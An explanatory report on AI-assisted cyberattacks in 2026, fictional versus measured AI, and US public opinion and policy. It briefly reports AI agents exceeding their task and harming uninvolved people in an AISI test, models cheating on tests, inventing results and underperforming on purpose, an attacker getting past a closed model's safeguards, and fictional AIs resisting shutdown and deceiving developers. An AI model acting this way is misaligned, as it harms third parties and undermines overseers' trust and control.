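David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that AI helps attackers more than defenders, at least for now. Automated tools do well when they can tell whether they have succeeded, and an attacking agent can tell because an attack either works or it doesn't. Defence often has no such signal, since a quiet network may be secure or may contain an intruder nobody has noticed.

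Mistakes are also usually worse for defenders than for attackers. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon observes that some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by a defender and one caused by an attacker, except that they can berate the defender. A person therefore has to approve each risky step and answer for it, which slows defenders down to human speed.

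He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for analysts. For anything riskier, he says organisations should consider how far an action reaches, how much damage it could do, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether they can undo the action. He thinks nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough, but he tells organisations not to wait for a solution.

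The first argument that AI could help defenders is that it lets them find and fix flaws faster. If a software maker fixes a flaw before attackers find it, anyone who installs the update is protected from it. Horne said in November that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". An NCSC trial called Project DROMOS, which began as a four-week pilot, found hundreds of possible security problems in live government systems, some of them critical. Talos expects the surge in recorded flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. If so, defenders' backlog will be very large but finite, provided that new code contains fewer flaws than old code.

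Defenders also own the systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The annual review concludes that the "structural advantage" will therefore remain with defenders, but that this will take investment and disciplined use of AI. The two NCSC positions are consistent because Chismon's claim is mainly about the short term. Attackers can use the current tools immediately, while defenders still have to build their advantage.

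Google's researchers found that exploitation rose in 2026 mainly because attackers turned known, high-risk flaws into attacks more quickly, rather than because they discovered many new ones. Suppose a company installs every update 14 days after its release. If attackers need 30 days to develop an attack from the published fix, the company is safe. If AI cuts that time to five days, the same company is exposed for nine days. When attackers are this fast, finding and publishing more flaws helps organisations that patch quickly but can hurt those that patch slowly.

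The repair figures don't yet favour defenders, because maintainers had still not patched most of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported. Chismon's argument seems stronger for late 2026, particularly for small organisations with old systems and no security team. A large software company that can search and repair its own code may already be better off than before.

### Why harm may lag behind test scores

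Safeguards keep most attackers from using the best closed models freely, so many have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. The NCSC says the new frameworks are cheap to run partly because attackers can use capable open models or buy access to closed ones from illegal resellers. The timing is consistent with this, since Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's separate hacking tasks in June, and the NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September. That would be a lag of about seven months from a closed model's release to widespread misuse, but this is only one case, and Martin's account doesn't identify the models the attackers used. GTG-1002 didn't have to wait, because it got past the safeguards on a current closed model.

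Attackers also have little reason to use the most advanced abilities, such as discovering new flaws, while simpler ones work. The annual review found that even state-linked groups often got in through flaws that already had a patch. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases also by basic means.

Some harm will also appear late in the statistics. Spies try to stay hidden, and victims may never learn whether an intruder used AI. Anthropic could identify GTG-1002's work because the model ran on the company's servers, but publication still took about two months. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no developer can see it. There may also be less harm to find, because real defences stop more attacks than the tests suggest. Current data can't distinguish between these explanations.

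VulnCheck or Google could report the share of each month's newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within, say, 90 days. Old and new flaws would then be compared over the same length of time, and a rising share would mean that attackers were catching up. The typical time from a published fix to the first attack would show whether defenders had less time to install fixes.

Neither measure counts victims, so governments also need consistent totals of serious incidents, whether or not AI was involved. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to National Technology News' *‘Highly significant’ cyber-attacks rise by almost 50%, warns NCSC*. The number more than doubled while the best models still struggled to carry out complete attacks, so another doubling wouldn't by itself be evidence that AI was the cause.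 Only 18 of the 204 were in the more serious "highly significant" category, and a rise from 18 to 24 could easily be due to chance.

RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, about three quarters of them probably linked to states. Although that total is close to the 204, it covers a different kind of incident, so infrastructure needs a separate data series. If the NCSC keeps its reporting year, its 2027 review will cover September 2026 to August 2027, the first full reporting year since the rise in AI-assisted attacks began.

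## Measured AI beside fictional AI, and what the public believes

The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November 2026 were cheap and noisy, and they relied on old weaknesses. Films and novels usually show a single machine that can enter any system instantly and has plans of its own. Many more people have seen such a film than have read an AISI evaluation, so it matters how far fictional AI differs from measured AI and whether the fiction affects what people believe.

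Five works cover most of the range:

- In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute hires a human hacker to help it merge with a second AI, which the authorities forbid.
- In the Terminator films, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off, then hunts the survivors with robots.
- In *WarGames*, the film that prompted Reagan's question, a computer nearly starts a nuclear war because it is trying to win a game.
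- In the two latest Mission: Impossible films (2023 and 2025), an AI called the Entity gets into networks around the world, fakes voices and images, and takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another.
- *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story. An invented company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research until one of its systems, Agent-4, starts working against it. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

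| Trait | In the fiction | In tests and real attacks by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Skynet decides to exterminate humanity in a microsecond | GPT-6.2 Astra needed over five hours for its fastest attack on Zero Energy, and typically 15.4 |
| Cost | Rarely mentioned, and the owner is usually a government or very rich | $168 for a typical Astra attack on Zero Energy, and about $42 for a successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro |
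| Reach into any system | The Entity can enter almost anything with a network connection | Depends on the target and its defences |
| Need for human direction | Wintermute and the Entity rely on human helpers, but Skynet doesn't | None during attacks on test networks, though people chose the targets in the 2025 espionage campaign |
| Aims of its own | Central to all the stories except *WarGames* | The hacking tests don't establish any, but agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs of one AISI test |
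| Deception | Wintermute and the Entity impersonate people, and Agent-4 misleads its developers | Models cheat on some tests, sometimes invent results, and can do badly on purpose when told to |
| Scientific ability | Skynet invents time travel, and the systems in *AI 2027* take over AI research | Proofs of famous conjectures, and new proteins of which about 11% bound to their targets |

### Instant entry and a single will

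Films tend to portray fast computers as able to break into any system. In *WarGames*, the computer works out a ten-character launch code one character at a time. With 36 letters and digits to choose from, that takes at most 360 guesses (10 × 36), so the computer's speed hardly matters. This method works because the film's lock shows when each character is correct. A real lock would accept or reject only the whole code, which leaves 36¹⁰ possibilities, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

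Real models also depend on the target's weaknesses. Standard defences stopped most of Mythos Preview's otherwise successful attacks in ExploitGym, and Kimi K3.1 Pro usually failed against a small network with baseline protections. The teenager in *WarGames* is more realistic than the film's computer, since he gets in through an open telephone line and a guessable password. *Neuromancer* is also closer to reality on speed. Its hacker uses a stolen military program that takes an estimated six hours to break into a military target, which is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time on Zero Energy.

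The idea of a single machine with its own will fits the evidence even less well. Several competing companies make capable models, and each model runs as many separate copies that follow different people's instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy 12 times, and AISI had given it that goal each time.

The fear of uncontrolled AI still has some basis. In AISI's July incident, agents acted against real people and organisations that were no part of their task. The best fictional match is the computer in *WarGames*, which has no grudge and does harm because it pursues the goal it was given in a way nobody intended. Skynet's wish to survive and Agent-4's secret plans would require an aim that lasts across many situations. Hacking tests aren't designed to detect such aims, so they can't rule them out.

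### Where reality has caught up

Until April 2026, only fictional AIs had carried out a whole network attack by themselves. By December, two OpenAI models had done so in every completed run on a hardened network, though the network had no human defenders.

On this trait, real AI has gone further than the AI in *Neuromancer*. Wintermute needs a human to do its hacking, whereas the human spies in the 2025 espionage campaign had Claude do 80 to 90% of theirs. AI could also already imitate a friend's voice, as the Entity does, when the first of the two films came out.

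*AI 2027* is harder to judge because most of its story takes place after December 2026. Unlike the films, it gives dates and quantities, so readers can check it as time passes. In the story, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. In reality, Moonshot published a model in 2026 that was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and that anyone could download, which suggests an easier way to get a capable model than stealing one.

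### What the stories mostly missed

AI is cheap in hardly any of these stories. Skynet and Wintermute each need an owner with enormous resources, whereas an ordinary criminal can afford an attack like the one on Zero Energy, at $168. At that price, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attacks, if the attacker could get the computing power and avoid being blocked.

The films also give their heroes one machine to defeat. In the latest Mission: Impossible film, the heroes trap the Entity in a single storage device. Nobody could do that to an open-weight model with copies on thousands of computers. *AI 2027* is the exception, since OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of one programming agent by March 2027.

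AI also progressed in a different order from the one in fiction. The Terminator films show machines that walk, fight and pass for human, but contain little about mathematics. In November 2026, when nothing like a Terminator existed, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had helped to find. Models had trouble with physical objects even on a screen. For example, GPT-5.5 modelled a malformed bathroom for a freelance project. One likely reason robotics lagged behind mathematics is that a robot has to learn partly by moving real objects, which is far slower and more expensive than checking a proof.

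Defenders in the films rarely have AI of their own. In the first of the two Mission: Impossible films, intelligence staff copy their records on typewriters to keep them from the Entity. The NCSC now similarly advises organisations to take systems offline if they don't need the internet. But real defenders also use the same models as attackers, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Gibson's 1984 novel comes closest to this, because AIs built the defences around its hacker's main target.

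### Do films change what people think?

Supporters of autonomous weapons have accused campaigners of using science fiction to frighten the public. Political scientists Charli Carpenter, who had interviewed the campaigners, and Kevin Young tested this in a survey experiment published in 2018. They describe it in an article for Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research.

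Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed their answers. Separately, they asked half the sample which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, so these people had films in mind when they then gave their opinions. The other half answered the film question afterwards. Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference overall. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that the "killer robots" label didn't change support for a campaign to ban the weapons.

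People who had seen many science fiction films were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation, because Young and Carpenter couldn't control how many films people had seen. Heavy viewers may differ from other people in ways that also affect their views on weapons. The effect of question order among heavy viewers is better evidence that films influence those views, but it applies to a small group.

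*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested the images themselves in a survey of 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some then read that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Others read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both statements or neither. Each person also saw either no pictures or pictures of virtual assistants such as Alexa, friendly robots, or menacing film AIs (a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an Avengers film).

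Support for AI, scored from 0 to 4 based on questions about developing, funding and banning it, averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful statement and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. The pictures had no significant effect on their own and mattered only in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains and read the frightening statement, and highest (2.70) among those who saw the virtual assistants and read the hopeful one.

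That gap of about half a point is probably somewhat exaggerated, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups of roughly 120 people each. Even if neither text nor pictures had any effect, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between the extremes. But Bingaman and colleagues had reason to expect matching text and pictures to work best, which makes the pattern more believable. The combinations of text and pictures explained only about 2% of the differences in people's support.

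Both experiments tested a brief reminder, and nearly everyone already knows about the Terminator. If the films shaped people's views years earlier, one more picture might change nothing. ICDS (2018), an essay on autonomous weapons, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre wondering how the debate would look if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films, a question no survey experiment can answer.

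Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence about longer periods in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed people about AI, then interviewed 1,205 of them again about six months later. In the first survey, 11% had mentioned science fiction when asked what first came to mind about AI. People who watched more science fiction didn't become more or less supportive of AI than others over those months. People who followed technology news became more supportive, at a time when coverage was mostly favourable. Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits, and watching it was linked to falling support among people who often talked about technology. But these combinations explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes.

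Fiction may influence what people can imagine more than what they expect. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest, half of them before ChatGPT's release and half after. Fifty brought up science fiction without being asked. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Most thought the films exaggerated real problems, and only two called them highly realistic. The students described bad futures in detail, with uprisings and machine dictatorships, while their good futures were vague or resembled today's smart homes. The later group relied less on films because they had used AI themselves.

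Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot. If they are right, fiction could reduce public worry about some risks, and an average could hide effects in both directions. Sixty students in one city can't show how common either effect is.

Both experiments predate ChatGPT, so researchers would need to repeat them to find out whether the results still hold. For now, the evidence suggests that films give people names and pictures for their fears, but that a reminder of a film barely changes most people's opinions.

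### What people told pollsters in 2026

Americans were worried about AI in 2026, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. The table below compares four surveys:

- AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which came out on 30 September.
- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.
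- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which questioned about 1,300 adults in each of two rounds.

| Survey | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | Is AI in the US developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
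| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Which concerns you more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it? | 52% humans, 33% agents |
| Jain, May to June | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July | What impact will AI have on personal privacy and data security over the next 10 years? | 69% negative, 6% positive |
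| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March | What impact will AI have on medical research and discoveries over the next 10 years? | 57% positive, 16% negative |

The questions in the table are shortened. The widely reported 73% combines people who were very concerned and somewhat concerned about human survival. The question was about something that "could potentially" happen, so someone who thinks the chance is 1% could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". When the question was whether extinction is likely, only 27% agreed. The two results are compatible, but the 73% doesn't mean that three quarters of Americans expect AI to end humanity.

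More people worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, so their main fear was less like the films than one might conclude from the 73% figure. That fits the evidence on hacking, since people made the decision to attack in the known criminal and espionage cases.

None of these questions is only about AI hacking. The privacy and data security question comes closest, but it also covers companies that collect too much personal data. AIPI (2026), a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, asked about government testing of models, before release, for dangerous uses such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. A respondent who supports such tests might be thinking mainly of bioweapons, so even a large majority in favor wouldn't show how many people worry about hacking.

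Science was the main source of public optimism about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which more people expected AI to do good than harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances, and that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

American polls are a poor guide to the rest of the world. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos (2026), found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. People in all these regions can watch the same Hollywood films, so exposure to those films seems unlikely to explain much of the difference.

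### Did opinion move after the spring results?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys give the best answer because the center questioned mostly the same people before and after AISI's spring results. The first round ended on 20 March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the second ran from 16 June to 19 July.

| Opinion | February to March | June to July | Change (95% confidence interval) |
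|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 points (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 points (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 points (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The first two changes could easily be due to chance. The rise in opposition to data centres shows that the survey could detect a large shift. The share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI didn't rise (78% in the first round and 76% in the second). Many people probably never heard about the spring results, or didn't find them very different from other AI news.

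Concern about AI was already high by then. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular. The share was 50% in 2025 and 52% in late June 2026, but concern kept rising among adults under 30. Gallup (2026) also found that young adults had become more sceptical, and that attitudes overall had become less positive after two years of improvement.

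Quinnipiac's polls show a larger rise, but most of it came too early for the spring results to have caused it. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported on 30 March that 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. The figure was 53% in September.

Comparing results from different pollsters can easily mislead. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. Excluding them would raise Pew's figure to 75% and make AP-NORC's 64% look like a fall. YouGov (2026) got 71% in early May with a similar question. Differences of this size may come from the question wording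 and the answer options.

Public concern about AI may have risen later in the year. In mid-September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. By then, leaders of AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown, and warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news. These events are more likely to explain a rise in September than test results from April and May are.

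The parties have also moved apart over a longer period. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives (45% and 44%). Both groups could see the same films and read about the same tests, so political loyalties probably affect how people interpret them.

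### From opinion to policy

The US government's approach to AI changed sharply between May and June 2026, but public opinion about AI had hardly moved, so a shift in opinion can't explain the new policy. The long-standing majority for more regulation may have made the policy easier to adopt, but the public record suggests that warnings from companies and arguments among officials led to it. Public support for regulation didn't stop the White House from shortening the government's early access to new models.

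This influence is weak partly because few people base their vote on AI. Jain found that only 6% of voters placed it among their two most important issues. Of the 27% who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, most (a quarter of all voters) didn't rank it that highly, which leaves only about 2% of voters who did.

Voters who care about AI also have no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but a politician can agree with that and still oppose almost any particular law. Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, even though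 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

Data centres are a more promising place to look for public influence. Opposition to them rose quickly, and voters can picture one being built nearby more easily than they can picture a score on a cyber range. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres played a prominent part in major races before the November midterm elections. This shows that candidates responded to an issue voters cared about, but not that public opinion changed a law. Researchers could test for that kind of influence by comparing planning decisions in areas where opposition grew a lot with decisions in similar areas where it didn't.
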